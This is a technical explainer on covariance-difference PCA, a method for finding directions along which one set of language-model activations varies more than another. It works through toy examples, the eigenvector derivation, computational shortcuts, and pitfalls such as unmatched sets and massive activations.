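# Covariance-difference PCA: finding directions whose variance differs between two sets of activations

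## Means, variances and the question the method answers

Covariance-difference PCA compares two collections of a neural network's internal states and finds directions along which the states in one collection vary more than those in the other. A covariance matrix summarises how the states in each collection spread out. The method subtracts one matrix from the other, then analyses the difference as principal component analysis (PCA) analyses a single covariance matrix. Researchers make comparisons of this general kind to learn how a language model represents a concept, or what a round of training changed inside it.

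### Activations, and where two sets of them come from

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and each of these vectors is called an activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives the typical length of an activation as several thousand numbers. In most current language models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt.

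An activation is also a point in a space with as many axes as the vector has numbers. Distances, angles and directions work in this space as they do on paper, even with several thousand axes. Much research on the insides of language models rests on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that how far an activation extends along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, report support for the weaker claim that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence against the claim that all of them do. They also note that in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, no operation singles out the individual axes. A concept's direction can therefore lie at any angle to the axes, and someone who inspected the numbers one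 at a time could easily miss it, which is a reason to search over all directions at once.

The two sets of activations can come from two kinds of prompt or two kinds of behaviour. To study refusal, for instance, researchers store a model's activations on requests it should refuse and on matched requests it should carry out. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) instead compares altruistic with non-altruistic answers from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and a pair counted only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

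A third source is one model before and after training. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,000 prompts, half harmful requests and half harmless instructions, through chat models and the base models they were built from. Because the prompts are identical, any difference between the two sets comes from the training rather than the text. The text doesn't have to relate to the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the first few tokens of random text are often enough to reveal a trace of what a model learned in fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same idea to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

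Whatever their source, A will stand for the target set and B for the background set, the one whose covariance matrix the method subtracts.

### Mean, variance and covariance

Film reviews make a convenient example. Set A holds four reviews that disagree about a film, and set B holds four that all praise it. Suppose a toy model whose activations have only two numbers. The first rises with how favourable the review is and the second with its length, and both count from a neutral zero. The opinion values are −3, −1, 1 and 3 in A, and 1, 2, 2 and 3 in B. The length values, in the same order, are 4, −4, −4 and 4 in both sets. (In a real model no axis comes with a label like this. The labels only make the picture readable.)

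The mean of a set is its average activation, found by averaging each coordinate separately. A has mean (0, 0) and B has mean (2, 0). The mean-difference vector, written δ, is the mean of A minus the mean of B, here (−2, 0). It points from B's mean to A's, towards less favourable opinion. Barez and colleagues describe this subtraction as a popular way to build a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations during generation to change what the model writes.

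Variance measures spread, and in more than one dimension it depends on the direction. To find the variance along a direction v, a vector of length 1, we project each point perpendicularly onto the line through v and average the squared distances of the projections from their mean. The variance along the opinion axis is 5 for A and 0.5 for B, and along the length axis it is 16 for both.

The covariance matrix Σ stores this information for every direction. For two numbers, it is a two-by-two table whose diagonal holds the variance of each number. The other two entries both hold their covariance, which is the average product of the two numbers' deviations from their means. If long reviews tended to be favourable, the covariance would be positive and the cloud would tilt upwards to the right. In the example, the covariance is zero and the cloud's long axis is vertical. The formula vᵀΣv gives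 the variance along any direction v. For A, the variance along the direction halfway between the two axes is (5 + 16)/2 = 10.5.

All these deviations are measured from the set's own mean, so adding the same vector to every activation in A would move the mean but leave Σ_A unchanged.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction. The matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips an eigenvector, keeping it on the same line, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the cloud is drawn as an ellipse, the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix run along the ellipse's long and short axes, at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes.

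Ordinary PCA finds these eigenvectors for one set and ranks them by eigenvalue. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. For set A, the first component is length, with variance 16, and the second is opinion, with variance 5. This ranking is correct, but a researcher interested in opinion would have to know to look past the first component.

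The direction of largest variance is sometimes the interesting one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. The first component ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. They also computed a mean-difference vector, the average activation for the model's default assistant persona minus the average across characters. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. They still recommend the mean difference to anyone repeating the work, because the first component may not have the same meaning in another model.

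Two sets of activations can also differ along a direction that the leading components of PCA do not show. *Fresh in memory* (2025) concerns models trained on two datasets in sequence, whose activations encode which dataset came later. A linear probe, a classifier that reads a single direction, detects this signal. But the first two principal components of the pooled activations each explain less than 7% of the variance, and the datasets overlap completely when plotted on them.

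### Two different questions

The mean-difference vector between sets A and B gives the position of A's average relative to B's. Covariance-difference PCA instead finds the directions along which A is more spread out than B. It does this by taking the eigenvectors of the covariance-difference matrix, ΔΣ = Σ_A − Σ_B. Each eigenvector is a variance-change direction, and its eigenvalue is A's variance along it minus B's.

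In the film example, the subtraction leaves 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 along opinion and 16 − 16 = 0 along length. Length, which came first in ordinary PCA, cancels because it varies equally in both sets. That leaves opinion, along which the reviews in A vary more than those in B. The mean-difference vector happens to lie on the same axis, but it is there because A is less favourable on average. Swapping in other reviews with the same length values separates the difference in means from the difference in variances.

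| Set A | Set B | Mean of A minus mean of B, along opinion | Variance of A minus variance of B, along opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (−3, −1, 1, 3) | All praise (1, 2, 2, 3) | −2 | 4.5 |
| Mixed (−3, −1, 1, 3) | All lukewarm (−1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.5 |
| All hostile (−3, −2, −2, −1) | All praise (1, 2, 2, 3) | −4 | 0 |

When the comparison set is lukewarm reviews, the mean-difference vector is zero and the difference in spread is as large as before. When hostile reviews are compared with praise, the means differ but the spread does not, so covariance-difference PCA finds nothing, even though any reader could tell the two sets apart.

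The mean-difference vector points from B's mean to A's, and its length is the distance between them. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. Covariance-difference PCA can therefore show that A varies more than B along the line between praise and hostility, but not whether A is on average closer to one or the other.

The same two questions arise in neuroscience and genetics. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) distinguish between asking which neurons fire more in one condition and asking which groups of neurons rise and fall together more. They consider the second question subtler and note that it has fewer established methods.

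Two sets of text activations can differ clearly in one respect, mean or spread, and hardly at all in the other. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared pairs of text collections, with 100 sentences in each, in the models GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. They measured separation by dividing the distance between sentences from different collections by the distance within a collection, so 1.0 means no separation. They measured the difference in spread as the size of the difference between the two covariance matrices relative to the matrices' average size, so 0 means identical spread. In GPT-OSS-20B, sentences on computer science against sentences from Shakespeare scored 1.41 for separation and 1.24 for spread, so both the centres and the shapes of the clouds differ. Hateful against non-hateful tweets scored 1.01 and 0.42, which means almost no separation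 and a modest difference in spread. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, they found a difference in spread at least as large as the observed one about 2.5% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 13% of the time in BERT-large, which is some evidence of a real difference in the first model and very little in the second. A single score for the whole matrix doesn't show which directions carry the difference, but the eigenvectors of ΔΣ would.

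When set A contains subgroups with different means, the gap between them adds to A's variance. Much of the variance of the mixed reviews, for example, comes from the gap between the reviewers who liked the film and those who did not. *Skin-Deep* can use this effect because each of its two sets mixes harmful and harmless prompts. If training pushes the activations for the two kinds apart, the trained model's activations will spread out along the line between them. Lee and colleagues found such directions. In four models they examined closely, held-out prompts separated along the leading direction, with the harmful and harmless averages 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart. However, they gave the base model's covariance a weight of 100 in the subtraction, so the result supports the general approach but does not show that an unweighted subtraction would have found the same directions.

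### Where the method comes from

Covariance-difference PCA is a special case of contrastive PCA, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues introduced in a 2017 preprint, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, and published in Nature Communications in 2018 as *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*. They designed contrastive PCA to remove variation that a target dataset shares with a background dataset. In one demonstration, the target was a set of handwritten 0s and 1s superimposed on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly captured variation in the grass, but the two digits formed separate clusters once the researchers subtracted the covariance of plain grass photographs.

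The method was designed to show structure within the target more clearly. Abid and colleagues stress that it is not meant to tell the target from the background, and that the best directions for that task may be different. In the film example, the method finds a direction that sorts the reviews in A by opinion, but this direction does not show whether a given review belongs to A or B.

Contrastive PCA multiplies the background covariance by a contrast weight α before subtracting it from the target covariance. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary PCA on the target, and setting α = 1 gives covariance-difference PCA. Each eigenvalue is a difference between two variances only when α = 1, which is also the only value that treats the two sets equally. De Oliveira and colleagues write out this unweighted form and use both ends of the ranking, where the largest eigenvalues mark directions of greater variance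 in A and the smallest, which can be negative, mark directions of greater variance in B. Exchanging A and B reverses the sign of every eigenvalue and leaves the directions unchanged.

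## Computing the directions, with a worked example

The film-review example had two axes, and the sets differed in spread along only one of them. An example with four axes can show most of the results the calculation can produce. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated within each set and have the variances below, and that the two means are equal except on axis 3, where A's mean is 6 units higher than B's.

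| Axis | Variance in A | Variance in B | Mean of A minus mean of B | Variance of A minus variance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | −5 |

In matrix form, Σ_A = diag(100, 4, 1, 1) and Σ_B = diag(90, 1, 1, 6), where diag is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference is ΔΣ = diag(10, 3, 0, −5). A diagonal matrix only scales vectors that lie along an axis, so the four axes are the variance-change directions, and their eigenvalues are in the last column of the table.

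Axis 1 ranks first, although its variance is only a ninth larger in A than in B, because the eigenvalues are differences in variance. Ranking by the ratio of variances would put axis 2 first. Axis 3 has an eigenvalue of 0 even though the two means lie six standard deviations apart along it, because each covariance matrix measures spread about its own set's mean. Axis 4 has a negative eigenvalue because B varies more along it than A does.

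In a real model, nearly every entry of ΔΣ is non-zero and the directions lie at an angle to the axes, so we have to calculate them.

### From a maximum to an eigenvector

A's variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣ_A v, and B's is vᵀΣ_B v. We want the v that makes the first exceed the second by as much as possible:

maximise vᵀΣ_A v − vᵀΣ_B v = vᵀΔΣ v, subject to vᵀv = 1.

The constraint matters because doubling the length of v would quadruple the expression without changing the direction. A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, builds the constraint into the function:

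L(v, λ) = vᵀΔΣ v − λ(vᵀv − 1).

At a maximum the derivative with respect to v is zero. Since ΔΣ is symmetric, the derivative is 2ΔΣ v − 2λv, and so

ΔΣ v = λv.

This is the eigenvector equation. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀΔΣ v = λ, so the multiplier λ equals A's variance minus B's along v. The derivation works for any symmetric matrix, even one that isn't a covariance matrix. The research group EleutherAI gives the same derivation for a truth probe that adds some covariance matrices and subtracts others.

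Every eigenvector satisfies the equation, including those at which the difference is smallest or merely level. To see which one gives the maximum, write v as a combination of the perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and

vᵀΔΣ v = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …

The difference in variance along any direction is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It can't exceed the most positive eigenvalue or fall below the most negative one, and it reaches those limits along the corresponding eigenvectors.

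In the example, the direction halfway between axes 1 and 4 has a difference of (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5. A direction with a third of its squared length on axis 1 and two thirds on axis 4 has a variance of 34 in both sets, so its difference is zero. This direction is not an eigenvector, and someone who tested only it would miss the differences of 10 along axis 1 and −5 along axis 4.

*Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Li, Jones and Engelhardt, 2021) describes the same maximum geometrically. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a centred activation is its squared extent along a line plus its squared distance from that line. The length doesn't depend on the line, so the larger the variance along the line, the smaller the mean squared distance from it. The leading direction is the line that minimises A's mean squared distance from it minus B's, with each set centred on its own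 mean. This difference is 6 − 8 = −2 for axis 1 and 102 − 97 = 5 for axis 2.

Abid and colleagues call one direction more contrastive than another if it has more variance in the target and no more in the background, or less in the background and no less in the target. No direction can be more contrastive than the leading one, because it would then have a larger variance difference, and the leading direction already has the largest. But many directions can share this property. Axis 2 has it too in the example, because axis 1 has more variance in A but also far more in B.

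### Negative eigenvalues

ΔΣ usually has some negative eigenvalues, unlike a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are variances and so can't be negative. The eigenvalues of ΔΣ add up to A's total variance minus B's. In the example, they are 10, 3, 0 and −5, which add up to 8, the same as 106 − 98. If the two totals are equal but the covariance matrices differ, at least one eigenvalue must be negative.

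Both ends of the list can matter. If A holds a model's activations after a round of training and B holds those from before, the positive end contains the directions along which training increased the variance, and the negative end those along which training reduced it. Eigenvalues near zero, in the middle of the list, mark directions along which the variance hardly changed, so a researcher has little reason to examine them. Axis 3 would be one of these directions.

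Running PCA on each set and comparing the variances can't replace the subtraction, because the eigenvalues of the difference also depend on how the two sets' directions line up. Li and colleagues derive a condition under which the eigenvalues of the separate covariance matrices guarantee that the first few eigenvalues of the difference are positive. In the example, the separate eigenvalues are 100, 4, 1, 1 for A and 90, 6, 1, 1 for B. With a contrast weight of 1, they guarantee only one positive eigenvalue, though the difference has two. With a different alignment, where A's variance of 100 lay on the same axis as B's 6 and A's 4 on the same axis as B's 90, the eigenvalues of the difference would be 94, 0, 0 and −86.

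Because some eigenvalues are negative, the one of largest magnitude need not be the most positive, as EleutherAI points out. Software often ranks eigenvalues by magnitude, which makes no difference for ordinary PCA. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the function eigsh finds a few eigenvectors of a large symmetric matrix. Its default setting, "LM", selects the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, according to SciPy's *Sparse eigenvalue problems with ARPACK*. In the example, a request for two directions would return those with eigenvalues 10 and −5, and a careless user would mistake axis 4, whose eigenvalue is −5, for a direction along which A varies more. The setting "LA" selects the most positive eigenvalues, and "SA" selects the most negative.

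Singular value decomposition, a factorisation that works for any matrix, has the same effect. The singular values of ΔΣ are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, here 10, 5, 3 and 0. *PRISM-Δ* (2026), a method for steering a language model towards highlighted parts of its prompt, ranks directions this way. It decomposes the difference between the cross-covariance matrices of a positive and a negative condition. These matrices record how the coordinates of one set of vectors vary with those of another. The leading directions are those along which the conditions differ most, regardless of which has the larger values. This ranking is reasonable if the sign of the difference doesn't matter, but it can't show which set is more spread out.

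An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, unlike an eigenvalue's, so EleutherAI uses labelled examples to decide which end of its direction represents truth. Without labels, a researcher can adopt a convention, such as making the entry of v with the largest absolute value positive, so that repeated runs give the same sign.

### More than one direction

As in ordinary PCA, each later direction maximises the same quantity among vectors perpendicular to all earlier directions. Abid and colleagues note that each step is the original problem in a space with one fewer dimension. A single eigendecomposition therefore gives all the directions.

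We can also look for a whole k-dimensional subspace at once. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The differences in variance along these columns add up to the trace of VᵀΔΣV, the sum of its diagonal entries, so the problem becomes

maximise tr(VᵀΔΣV), subject to VᵀV = I.

The solution is to use the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues as the columns of V, as Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review of methods for comparing a target dataset with a background. The reasoning is the same as for one direction. The trace is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues in which no weight can exceed 1 and the weights add up to k, so it is largest when the k largest eigenvalues each have weight 1. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, solve the same kind of problem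 in a language model, with one class as the target and the average of several other classes as the background.

The largest possible trace for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the example is 10, 13, 13 and 8. Adding a direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers the trace, whereas in ordinary PCA the explained variance never falls as k grows. A researcher who wants the subspace along which A varies more should leave out directions with negative eigenvalues, and in practice those with small positive ones too, since these may be noise.

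Maximizing the trace determines the subspace but not the axes inside it, because rotating the columns of V within that subspace leaves the trace unchanged. The eigendecomposition gives specific axes unless two eigenvalues are equal, in which case any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is equally valid.

### The algorithm

With the contrast weight set to 1, the procedure that Abid and colleagues give for contrastive PCA comes to five steps:

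1. Subtract A's mean from every activation in A, and B's mean from every activation in B.
2. For each set, multiply every centred activation x by its own transpose to form the matrix xxᵀ, and average these matrices over the set. The averages are Σ_A and Σ_B.
3. Subtract to get ΔΣ = Σ_A − Σ_B.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of ΔΣ with a routine for symmetric matrices, and sort the eigenvalues from most positive to most negative, keeping their signs.
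5. Keep the leading k eigenvectors, and some from the other end if directions of greater variance in B are also of interest.

The averaging in step 2 is easy to get wrong because it makes no difference in ordinary PCA, where summing the matrices gives the same eigenvectors. Li and colleagues point out that it does matter in the contrastive case unless the two sets are equally large. Summing has the same effect as using a contrast weight equal to the size of B divided by the size of A. If B in the example had twice as many activations as A, the difference between the sums would be proportional to Σ_A − 2Σ_B = diag(−80, 2, −1, −11). Axis 2 would then come first and axis 1 last, only because B had more data.

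For activations of 4,096 numbers, ΔΣ has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold and decompose. EleutherAI notes that a program can update the covariance matrices as it reads through a large dataset, without keeping the activations in memory, so storage depends on the length of an activation and not on how many there are. It also recommends Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading eigenvector without a full decomposition. Subtracting two large, nearly equal variances leaves a small difference with a large relative rounding error, so it is safer to accumulate the matrices at higher precision than the 16-bit numbers in which many models store activations.

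### When there are few activations

Researchers often have a few hundred activations with several thousand numbers each. Most of ΔΣ is then redundant, because every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is a combination of the centred activations. Ordinary PCA avoids this redundancy by taking the singular value decomposition of the data matrix instead of forming the covariance matrix. Akimoto (2017), in *Fast Eigen Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, explains that this shortcut fails when some data points have negative weights, because it multiplies each point by the square root of its weight, which is not real for a negative weight.

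A slightly longer route works. Divide each centred activation in A by the square root of A's size, do the same for B, and stack them all as the rows of a matrix M, with A's rows on top. Let J be a diagonal matrix with 1 for every row from A and −1 for every row from B, so J = diag(I, −I). Then

ΔΣ = MᵀJM.

Next, factor Mᵀ = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is a small square matrix with one row and one column per activation. Substituting gives

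ΔΣ = Q(RJRᵀ)Qᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is small and symmetric. If u is one of its eigenvectors, then Qu is an eigenvector of ΔΣ with the same eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalues of ΔΣ are zero.

Two activations per set are enough to follow the steps by hand. Suppose that A's lie at its mean plus and minus the vector (6, 0), and B's at its mean plus and minus (5, 2), in a plane somewhere inside a space of thousands of dimensions. With the first two columns of Q along the axes of that plane, the only non-zero part of RJRᵀ is

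| | |
|---|---|
| 11 | −10 |
| −10 | −4 |

where 11 is 36 − 25, −10 is −(5 × 2) and −4 is −(2 × 2). The eigenvalues are 16 and −9, with eigenvectors along (2, −1) and (1, 2). Along (2, −1), A's variance is 28.8 and B's is 12.8. All of A's variation lies along (6, 0) and all of B's along (5, 2), yet neither of these is a variance-change direction. In the four-axis example the directions coincided with the principal components of both sets only because I chose covariance matrices that share their axes.

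*On efficiently computing the eigenvalues of limited-memory quasi-Newton matrices* (Erway and Marcia, 2014) uses the same factorisation for matrices that arise in numerical optimisation, and credits the idea to Burdakov and colleagues. For l activations of d numbers, the work grows as dl² + l³ instead of d³. With 200 activations of 4,096 numbers, these expressions come to about 170 million and 69 billion. The saving disappears as l approaches d. For a family of matrices that can have negative eigenvalues, with up to 5,000 rows, Erway and Marcia's results matched a direct calculation to within a relative error of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Akimoto timed a similar algorithm on very long vectors and found that allowing negative weights took only about 1.3 times as long as the ordinary shortcut.

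Another method uses the matrix JMMᵀ, which contains only inner products between activations. Abid and colleagues derive a version of it to extend contrastive PCA to non-linear features. JMMᵀ is not symmetric and can lack a full set of eigenvectors, as Shirokov shows in *A note on the hyperbolic singular value decomposition without hyperexchange matrices* (2018). This happens when both sets vary along some direction and the variances cancel exactly, as on axis 3. The problem affects only the eigenvalue zero, so Abid and colleagues' version is sound because they solve only for non-zero eigenvalues. RJRᵀ doesn't have this problem because it is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

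The factorisation also shows that a positive eigenvalue is weak evidence of a real difference in variance when the samples are small. With 100 activations in each set and 4,096 dimensions, centring reduces the rank of each set to 99. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, ΔΣ then has exactly 99 positive eigenvalues, 99 negative ones and 3,898 zeros. The counts are the same even when both sets come from the same source and differ only by chance. The zeros aren't evidence of equal variance either, because neither sample varies at all along those directions.

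### PCA on paired differences

Burns and colleagues, who introduced Contrast-Consistent Search in 2022, also proposed a simpler method that is easy to confuse with covariance-difference PCA. It looks for a direction that tracks truth by taking the difference between a model's activations on each statement and on its negation, then running PCA on these difference vectors. Covariance-difference PCA instead takes the difference between the covariance matrices of the two sets of activations.

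Write X⁺ for the activations on the statements and X⁻ for those on the negations. EleutherAI expands the covariance of the difference vectors as

Cov(X⁺ − X⁻) = Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻) − Cov(X⁺, X⁻) − Cov(X⁻, X⁺).

The formula adds the two covariance matrices and subtracts the cross-covariances, which measure how the two members of a pair vary together. A direction scores high if both sets vary a lot along it, and even higher if one member of a pair tends to be high when the other is low. EleutherAI argues that this suits the search for a truth direction, because a consistent speaker who is confident of a statement should reject its negation.

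The two methods give different answers on the four-axis example, and the paired method's answer depends on which activations are paired with each other. In the table, the activations in a pair are uncorrelated unless a correlation is listed.

| Axis | ΔΣ | Paired differences, members unrelated | Paired differences, correlation of 0.99 on axis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 190 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
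| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −5 | 7 | 7 |

With unrelated pairs, axis 1 ranks first because both sets vary so much along it. If pairs are closely matched on axis 1, as when both members share a topic, nearly all the variance of their differences along that axis disappears. Axis 4 then ranks first, although A varies less than B there. If axis 2 represented the model's verdict on each statement, and the verdict flipped within pairs with a correlation of −0.99, the variance of the differences along axis 2 would rise from 5 to about 9 and axis 2 would rank first.

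ΔΣ is the same in all these cases. Computing it doesn't require pairs, so the sets can differ in size and the order of activations within each set doesn't matter. Swapping the two sets doesn't change the covariance of the paired differences, so PCA on paired differences cannot show which set is more spread out, whereas covariance-difference PCA can.

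## Preparing the activations: sets, tokens, scale and origin

The algorithm returns directions for any two sets of activations, even poorly chosen ones. Whether the leading direction is related to the concept under study depends on which texts are used, which activations are taken from them, and how those activations are scaled and centred.

### Matching the two sets

In the film example, length cancelled because both sets had the same length values. If all the reviews in B were equally long, the variance along the length axis would be 16 in A and 0 in B, and length would rank first, ahead of opinion at 4.5. Any variation in A that B lacks can produce a direction like this, and nothing in the output marks it as unwanted.

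Length has roughly no effect on a mean-difference vector if the reviews in both sets are equally long on average, but covariance-difference PCA also needs the lengths to vary equally in both sets. Topic and format need to vary equally too. Suppose the texts in each set cover two topics whose average activations lie a distance g apart. If a share p of a set is on one topic, the gap adds p(1 − p)g² to the set's variance along the line between the topics. That is 0.25g² for an even split and 0.09g² for a 90 to 10 split. If A were split evenly and B were split 90 to 10, the topic direction would therefore have an eigenvalue of about 0.16g², even if the concept of interest had no effect.

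An unbalanced mix of topics can also distort a steering vector built from class means. When Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of their examples from one of five topic groups, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with that topic's direction.

Abid and colleagues recommend a background set that contains the variation the researcher wants to remove but not the pattern of interest. To find subgroups among mice that had received shock therapy, they used untreated mice as the background, since these probably have similar natural variation. In a study of people from five Mexican states, ordinary PCA mostly showed how much European ancestry each person had. They chose a background of people from Mexico and Europe, in which the same variation dominates, and after the subtraction people from the same state lay closer together. The items in B did not correspond one to one with those in A in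 either study, and they don't need to, since only the unwanted covariance has to be similar.

With text, though, one-to-one matching is often easy and makes the unwanted variation more likely to cancel. *Activation Projection Explainer*, a guide to a tool for viewing activations, describes such a design. Qwen3-32B processes each prompt twice, once followed by an answer in the style of evidential decision theory and once by an answer in the style of causal decision theory, a rival account of rational choice. Every scenario appears once in each set, so the choice of scenarios should add about the same variance to both. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts through both of their models and also matched the harmful and harmless prompts by token count. Otherwise, a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts might partly have separated long from short ones.

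Matching the texts doesn't equalise their activations. Activations for the same topics may be further apart in one condition than in the other, and topic will then appear as a variance-change direction. This difference is real, even if it isn't the one the researcher was looking for.

### Which token and which layer

Each text yields one activation per token, so a researcher has to keep one, average them or keep them all. Lee and colleagues compared token positions in five chat models by measuring how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lay along the leading direction. The distance was 2.8 to 7.4 standard deviations at the last token and 2.0 to 4.6 for the average over tokens. It was only 0.20 to 0.26 at the first token after the beginning-of-sequence token, because the words that make a request harmful come later.

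The last token is a good default for a property of a whole prompt, but its activation also depends on which token it is. *Activation Projection Explainer* gives an example from layer 0, where an activation is just the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up before processing any context. A probe at this layer could tell the two kinds of answer apart better than chance because they tended to end in different tokens. The means of the two sets were only 0.4 apart there, compared with 144.7 at layer 63. Similarly, if the texts in A end in many different words and those in B all end in a full stop, covariance-difference PCA will find directions that reflect the variety of endings, especially in early layers. Ending every text with the same tokens avoids this, and the formatting that chat models use often does so automatically.

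Averaging over a text's tokens avoids relying on a single token, but it makes the variance depend on text length. If the tokens of a text vary independently around the text's mean with variance s², this adds s²/T to the variance of an average over T tokens. A set of short texts will then look more spread out than a set of long ones. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the effect should be smaller than the formula implies, but it doesn't disappear. Keeping every token as a separate sample gives far more data, but long texts then count for more than short ones, and the covariance mostly describes how tokens differ within a text.

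The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. Lee and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in eight models with chat formatting. It peaked between 38% and 97% of the way through the network in seven of them, but at layer 1 of 32 in the eighth. They warn that an early peak may reflect the format of the input. In the last layers, a difference may reflect the token the model is about to produce. That is a reason to prefer the middle layers, but they have a problem too.

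### A few enormous activations

In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have activations far larger than all the others, called massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports tokens whose activations are hundreds or even thousands of times the size of the rest. The extreme values occur in a handful of coordinates and rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so the activations of these tokens all lie close to one line.

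The first token of a text is almost always one of the affected tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every item of a model's vocabulary at the first position and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations, depending on the model. Attention normally mixes in information from other tokens, but the first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes it towards a direction that an early layer amplifies enormously. The large values persist until the last few layers cancel them. Full stops and newlines can behave the same way.

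A covariance matrix averages squared deviations, so a few such tokens can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer of ten models. They had already subtracted the mean, so centring doesn't solve the problem, though leaving out the first token does in some models.

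| Model | Share of variance on first component, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell to 15% once Delisle and Tan also left out the tokenizer's special tokens. The result for Llama-3.1-8B depended on the token that normally marks the beginning of a sequence. When they ran the model without it, dropping the first position lowered the share only from 98% to 91%. A researcher who adds this token to one set and not the other could therefore accidentally create a large difference in variance.

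Even with identical settings, a difference in text length can produce a misleading direction. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a variance of 1 along every direction and that the first token of each text lies 1,000 units away from them along one direction. (In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is only about 16 times the typical length of an ordinary activation.) If we keep every token, and A consists of 128-token texts and B of 160-token texts, the formula p(1 − p)g² gives an extra variance of about 7,750 in A and 6,210 in B. The leading variance-change direction would then have an eigenvalue of about 1,540, but it would reflect only the shorter texts in A. Delisle and Tan's measurements also vary with text length. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the first component held 88% of the variance for passages of 128 tokens and 67% for passages of 512.

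Averaging over tokens doesn't help, because the average would still lie 20 units along that direction for a 50-token text and 10 units for a 100-token text. Taking only the last token usually helps, unless some texts end in a full stop or newline that has a massive activation.

A more general remedy is to discard activations above some length. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length. This removed 0.8% of the tokens, about one per 128-token passage, and the first component's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median gave the same result. In a later layer, however, the twenty-fold cutoff removed nothing and the share stayed at 75%, so it helps to plot the lengths before choosing a cutoff, which must be the same for both sets.

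Deleting the first principal component from every activation can also delete the concept. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.99 between the first component and the mean-difference vector of the two classes in pooled activations from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Not every model has massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the design. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design and 520 when they normalised the output of each block as well as its input. It fell to 92 when they kept the output normalisation but replaced the input normalisation with one applied only to queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives. Both modified models predicted text about as well as the standard one.

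### When one set is a stretched copy of the other

Suppose that every activation in A is a copy of one in B, moved 10% further from the mean. Variance is a squared quantity, so Σ_A = 1.21 Σ_B and

ΔΣ = 0.21 Σ_B.

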